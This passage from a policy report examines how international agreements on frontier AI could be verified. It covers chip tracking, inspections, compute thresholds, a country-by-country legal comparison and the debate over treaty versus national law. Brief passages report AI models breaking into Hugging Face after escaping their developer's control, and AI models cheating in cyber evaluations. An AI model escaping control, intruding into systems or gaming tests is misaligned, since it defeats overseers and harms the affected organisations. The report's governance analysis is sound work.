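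*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check the operator's list by repeating a sample of the declared work in another data centre that both sides trust, although building one would be difficult. Inspectors could also limit how much data passes between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside the group but only slow ones to the outside. This is enough to answer users' questions, but it makes training a large model across groups inefficient. For this, inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

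Cloud companies' records can also help check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software identified AI training from such records with 95% accuracy, but the users were cooperative, and nobody had systematically tested the software against people who disguised their work. A developer could also split a job between providers, and only an authority that could combine records from several companies would be likely to notice. For example, training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which could in theory be divided into 58 pieces of 10^22 FLOP.

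### Finding undeclared chips and secret projects

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, but a developer can spread a training run across many ordinary-looking buildings. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras straight away.

Chips could also help to verify their own location. A server sends a chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version of this check would cost less than $1 million over several years. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

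People may be more likely than sensors to expose a secret project. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology in or around the chips. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which are the closest to ready. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A project with thousands of engineers would be hard to hide, but a small team with automated researchers might stay hidden for much longer.

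### What is ready

This table shows what each method would need from the country under inspection and how ready the methods are, as judged by Baker and colleagues, Ansari, and Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | Ready? | National law needed |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and cloud records | Yes, if companies cooperate | Duty to report, with penalties for lying |
| Data-centre inspections | Yes | Right of entry |
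| Chip registers | Soon; trade data already help | Duty on sellers and owners to register chips |
| Sensors and devices attached to chips | Power meters yes; cheat-resistant systems no | Duty to allow installation |
| Counters and off-switches inside chips | No | Design rules for chipmakers |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes, with uncertain results | Protection from employers and prosecutors |
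| National intelligence | Yes, with uncertain results | None |

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods and found that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. Meters inside chips, for example, could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The United States and its allies could insist on such features while they dominate advanced chipmaking, but Ansari expects that dominance to end between 2032 and 2036, possibly before the meters are widespread. These ratings and dates are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret government projects may be further ahead.

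Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace verification technology, so a treaty could be signed before that technology matures. But an early treaty would require more inspectors in private buildings, so it would depend more on national law than one signed later.

### What a treaty body could not do alone

An international agency could do some of the checking without a competent national regulator. It could study satellite images, compare customs records, receive tips from whistleblowers and examine sales data from chipmakers in other countries. It could also test models at its own facilities. If a small country had the right laws but too few experts, the agency could supply most of the inspectors.

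The draft treaty would give the agency's inspectors access to a suspected site, such as a data centre, within 24 hours, but they could not force their way in if a company refused entry. Under the American law on chemical weapons inspections, officials who are refused entry have to ask a judge for a warrant, and for a surprise inspection of a suspected violation they need probable cause. The draft treaty requires only "credible information", so a tip might be enough for the agency but not for the judge. National law would have to set a standard that inspectors could meet, and judges would have to be available at short notice.

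A chip register also needs national authority. The agency could keep the international list, but only a government can require every owner and reseller in its country to report, and punish those who don't. Reports from six companies would be a good start but would miss many second-hand sales.

The agency could recommend sanctions against a country, but only national courts could fine a developer or imprison an engineer. The agency would also need national authorities to carry out an order to pause training. Off-switches in chips might one day let an international body stop a training run directly, but many governments would see that as a threat to their sovereignty.

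To protect trade secrets, the agency could limit what its inspectors see and record. If an inspector sold a company's training methods to a competitor, the company would also need a court that could punish the theft or award damages. International officials usually have legal immunity for their official work, so the treaty would have to specify when the agency must waive it. Without these protections, companies would have a good argument for keeping inspectors out.

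Whistleblowers also depend on national law. The draft treaty would cancel secrecy agreements that stop employees from reporting violations and would offer whistleblowers asylum, but a court in the employee's own country would decide whether the employer could sue. If the government itself owned the project being reported, domestic law might give little protection, and asylum abroad would matter more.

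## Comparing the national rules with what agreements would require

Any treaty on frontier AI would have to build on the laws countries already have. Those laws impose similar requirements on developers but differ in which models and dangers they cover, and hardly any of them apply before a training run starts.

### How similar the rules are

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six US state bills, three of which are now law, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments companies made in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. They differ on who has duties, which models and risks they cover, and how much harm counts as catastrophic.

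In May 2026, Epoch AI's records contained three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's strictest duties, which start at 10^25, would reach about eighteen models, while California's 10^26 threshold would reach only three. Both numbers are probably too low, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Still, a treaty that adopted California's threshold would leave out most of the models the EU supervises.

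CSIS thinks the rules are alike because many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups helped shape them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code. Negotiators would already share a vocabulary, which should help them. But CSIS also describes the shared measures as the minimum that everyone could accept. They leave out the stricter parts that state lawmakers removed, such as shutdown duties and release bans, which a treaty on catastrophic risk would need most.

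A 2024 comparison by Digital Policy Alert covered eleven sets of AI rules. More than half of their requirements concerned either compliance and transparency or standards for design and testing. Such counts are a good guide to what lawmakers write about but not to what they can enforce, because a Korean duty backed by a $20,000 fine counts as much as an EU duty backed by a fine of 3% of a company's turnover.

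The CSIS comparison leaves out China, but Siddiqui and colleagues compared Chinese and American documents and found strong overlap on topics such as how much users should be able to learn about an AI system. This overlap is useful for consumer protection, but it would not help an inspector find a hidden training run.

### The six questions, country by country

The answers below cover frontier AI under the rules in place in early December 2026, including the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027.

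| | Coverage | Information | Inspection | Power to stop | Durability | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Partly: models for the EU market, but not military AI or all internal models | Yes, for the models it covers: advance notice, risk reports, incidents | Partly: can test models, but has no general right to enter premises | Partly: can restrict or recall a model, but not clearly halt training | Partly: a statute, but the EU postponed other parts of it in eight months | Partly: public rules, but confidential reports |
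| US states | Partly: large developers, including internal use | Partly: incidents and risk summaries, but no notice of training | No: only Illinois requires audits, from 2028 | No: mainly fines | Partly: statutes, but Congress could override them | Partly: public safety frameworks, but confidential reports |
| US federal government | No: only companies that agree | Partly: what companies choose to share | Partly: tests by consent | Partly: can block exports, but not training at home | No: mostly orders and promises | No: testing framework unpublished |
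| China | Partly: public services, but not internal or military models | Partly: filings before launch, but no notice of training | Partly: can demand explanations of data and algorithms | Partly: can suspend a service | Partly: departments can rewrite most rules themselves | No: a list of services without their assessments |
| South Korea | Partly: models above 10^26 FLOP, but not defence | Partly: companies send in risk results | Partly: can enter offices, but refusal costs little | Partly: can order a violation to stop | Partly: a statute, but no fines until 2027 | No: results go to the ministry |
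| Japan | No: only a general duty to cooperate | No: companies can decline to answer | No | No | Partly: a statute, but voluntary guidance | Partly: public guidance |
| UK | No: only companies that agree | Partly: what testers learn | Partly: tests by consent | No | No: access nearly lapsed in 2026 | Partly: some published results |

A law that combined the EU's advance notice, South Korea's right of entry and China's power to suspend a service without going to court would meet many of a treaty's requirements. No country has all three. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has one of the weakest sets of rules at federal level. Existing laws almost everywhere leave out military projects, so even a treaty that copied the best of them on every point would miss those projects.

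### A training run above 10^27 FLOP

Suppose states agree that nobody may start a training run above 10^27 FLOP without giving notice and passing tests. A run of that size would take about 98 days on 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

The agreement would first have to define what to test before training, because the model would not exist yet. Testers could examine the developer's previous model, small trial models built with the same methods, and the security of the data centre. They could then test unfinished versions at fixed points during the run, starting at 10^26 FLOP, after about ten days.

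**The EU.** The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a developer planning to train a model in Texas and sell it in Europe should estimate its training compute before the main run starts. A run of this size is far above the EU's threshold, so the developer would then have two weeks to send the Commission the estimate and explain it. If the developer doesn't, *Article 52* of the AI Act lets the Commission designate the model itself. The article also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, from which other governments could learn that the model exists, although the list need not appear before training ends.

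But the developer does not have to wait for an answer. If it made its estimate on the day the run began and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, it would have performed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP by then, which is above California's threshold.

The AI Office could then ask for the developer's technical documentation, which according to the European Commission must include the computing resources used and the energy consumed. The energy figure would be a useful check because 300,000 H100s might draw about 400 megawatts with cooling, and the electricity supplier would have its own record of that. The Office could also test the model if the documents did not settle the matter, but lawyers disagree about how far its powers extend before a model is released.

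The European Commission probably could not stop a training run. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets it request measures including market restrictions and recalls, but does not list a halt to training. The Commission might argue that a pause is a form of risk mitigation, but it would first need an evaluation that raised serious concern. The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces also gives providers procedural rights from EU product law, which normally include at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. The easiest way to get a pause would be for the developer to offer one, since the Commission can make such an offer binding.

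The EU would have to amend the AI Act to carry out the agreement, adding a waiting period before training, a power to refuse permission, and coverage of models that nobody plans to sell.

In the United States, the developer would not have to tell any federal official about the run. CAISI might learn of it if the developer had a testing agreement and chose to mention it. California would receive a summary of the risks from internal use, perhaps months after training began. The EU could therefore be the first authority to learn of a training run in Texas. It could share what it learned with a foreign regulator in confidence, but the United States has no federal AI regulator that clearly qualifies.

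CAISI could test unfinished versions of a model only with the developer's consent, and no official clearly has the power to stop a training run. California's Attorney General could go to court under general laws, as he has against OpenAI, but a judge would be unlikely to halt training before harm occurred.

A president could perhaps restore the duty to give notice without a new act of Congress, because Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national security. A later president could cancel the duty again, as Trump did. The other requirements of an agreement would need a statute. Of the bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act would require approval only before release. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to what an agreement would require because its evaluators would be inside the company during training.

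**China.** A Chinese developer would file with the CAC before opening a service to the public, long after training. Officials would probably know about a data centre of this size, since large building projects need an energy review, but they might not know what was running in it. The required safety tests mostly cover a chatbot's answers. No published AI rule gives the CAC a clear power to halt a training run, although the leadership could almost certainly have one stopped.

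Chinese government departments could issue a rule on notice and testing without a vote in the legislature. The planned AI law, which is to cover computing power, could give that rule a firmer basis. A military laboratory would probably need separate orders from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. China could adopt the rule faster than the EU or the United States, but it would have more trouble convincing them that it was complying.

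All three would also need to count compute the same way. With the EU's 30% tolerance, a developer could report a run of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP as 0.98 × 10^27 and start without permission. The agreement could require notice of runs above a lower level, such as 5 × 10^26 FLOP, to catch those near the limit.

### Two easier agreements

An agreement to share incident reports would need much less new law. In their September statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders asked governments for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes the Paris Call of November as a pledge to share warnings about such incidents, although the Call's text is vaguer.

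The EU already collects reports and may pass them on in confidence. It would mainly need to clarify that the duty covers models a company has not released. In the United States, the three states collect reports and can give them to the federal government, but their definition is too narrow to cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. Congress would need to pass a law creating a national reporting duty with a wider definition. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, so the CAC would probably hear of a similar break-in from the victim. But it might not learn that an AI model was responsible, or that a model had escaped without damaging anyone's network. China could fill these gaps with a short reporting rule for developers.

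Governments would still be reluctant to share details of how a model escaped, because those details may also explain how to break into a particular system. Reports under the first version of such an agreement would probably have to leave out technical methods until the victim had repaired the flaw.

Common tests before release would be harder, but China may be closest to having them. Its companies already test a chatbot before they open it to the public, and regulators could add questions about weapons and cyberattacks to the testing standard. Regulators would also have to cover companies that only publish a model's weights, because those companies probably do not have to file.

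In the EU, developers of the most capable models must already test them. The Commission could use the Code of Practice to encourage developers to adopt the agreed tests. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a court may have to confirm that this power covers models still in testing. The United States would need the least technical preparation because CAISI already runs such tests, but it would need the most new law because companies can refuse them.

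Governments would also have to accept one another's test results. The British institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a shared list of questions is not enough. Testers would need to see how the model reached its answers, and foreign testers might need an exemption from US export controls to do so.

### Should national laws or a treaty come first?

People who want national rules to come before international agreements argue that a government cannot keep a promise if it has neither the law nor the staff to carry it out. They add that a government learns what works by regulating its own companies, and that other countries can watch it do so before they sign an agreement. Komaitis (2026) warns in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that governments may come to depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. He wants countries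 to build expertise from the bottom up and connect it, as the internet's technical bodies did. One of those bodies writes the standards that let networks work together, others coordinate addresses in each region, and none controls the whole internet. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) also prefer a network in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, because they think only this form of cooperation can keep pace with AI.

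The history of weapons treaties supports this view. Many countries joined the Chemical Weapons Convention without the laws it requires, and in 2025 a third of its members still did not have a complete set. Britain, by contrast, built a skilled AI testing institute within three years without a treaty, and other countries now use its tools.

The internet is a less convincing precedent. Network owners have a strong reason to follow the common standards, because a network that ignores them cannot connect to the others. But an AI developer loses nothing by skipping a safety test, and may release its model sooner.

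Some people want an international agreement first because, as Baker and colleagues noted, a state may refuse to limit its own AI unless it can trust its rivals to do the same. National rules would then stay weak however much experience regulators gained. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, gives some evidence of this in its survey *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026). It reports that the Trump administration rolled back most of Biden's safety rules and focused more on global competition, while in the EU, pressure from industry and some member states led to calls for a simpler AI Act.

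Foreign competition seems to limit how strict AI rules become, but it has not stopped governments from passing them. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all passed frontier AI laws during the same race, and the EU kept its rules for the most capable models when it postponed others. Domestic lobbying also limits the rules. Companies lobbied against SB 1047, and they would lobby against the laws needed for a treaty too.

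The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because whether a country can act alone depends on the rule. Duties to give notice and report incidents burden developers little, so a country can adopt them alone. If it adopted a power to halt training, it could lose its lead. A legislature could pass that power now and let it take effect only when rival countries have passed the same. Some American states have joined a similar agreement on how to elect the president, which takes effect only when enough states have joined. The condition might never be met, but a foreign government could at least read the law before negotiating.

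In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) reject binding agreements altogether and would rely on American leadership instead. They argue that countries cheat when their security is at stake, so a treaty would hold back the United States while its rivals caught up. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance, because inspectors would need access to models, data and code that no government or company would want to give. They consider nuclear weapons easier to control because the weapons require scarce materials and the goal is clear, whereas countries do not agree on what "safe" AI means.

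Many historical cases, including the Soviet biological weapons programme, support McBride and Thierer's point about cheating. It is a good argument against a treaty without inspections, but they are less persuasive on whether inspections are possible. They pointed out that companies had refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access, but by June 2026 five leading developers had agreed to tests by CAISI. A limit on training compute does not require a shared definition of safety, and inspectors could partly check compliance without reading any code. Advanced AI chips are also scarce because so few companies can make them. McBride and Thierer expected the cost of training leading models to fall quickly, which would make the models harder to monitor. The cost of matching an older model does fall quickly, but training the newest models still requires huge data centres.

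American leadership also does nothing about accidents in American companies, such as OpenAI's loss of control over the models that broke into Hugging Face.
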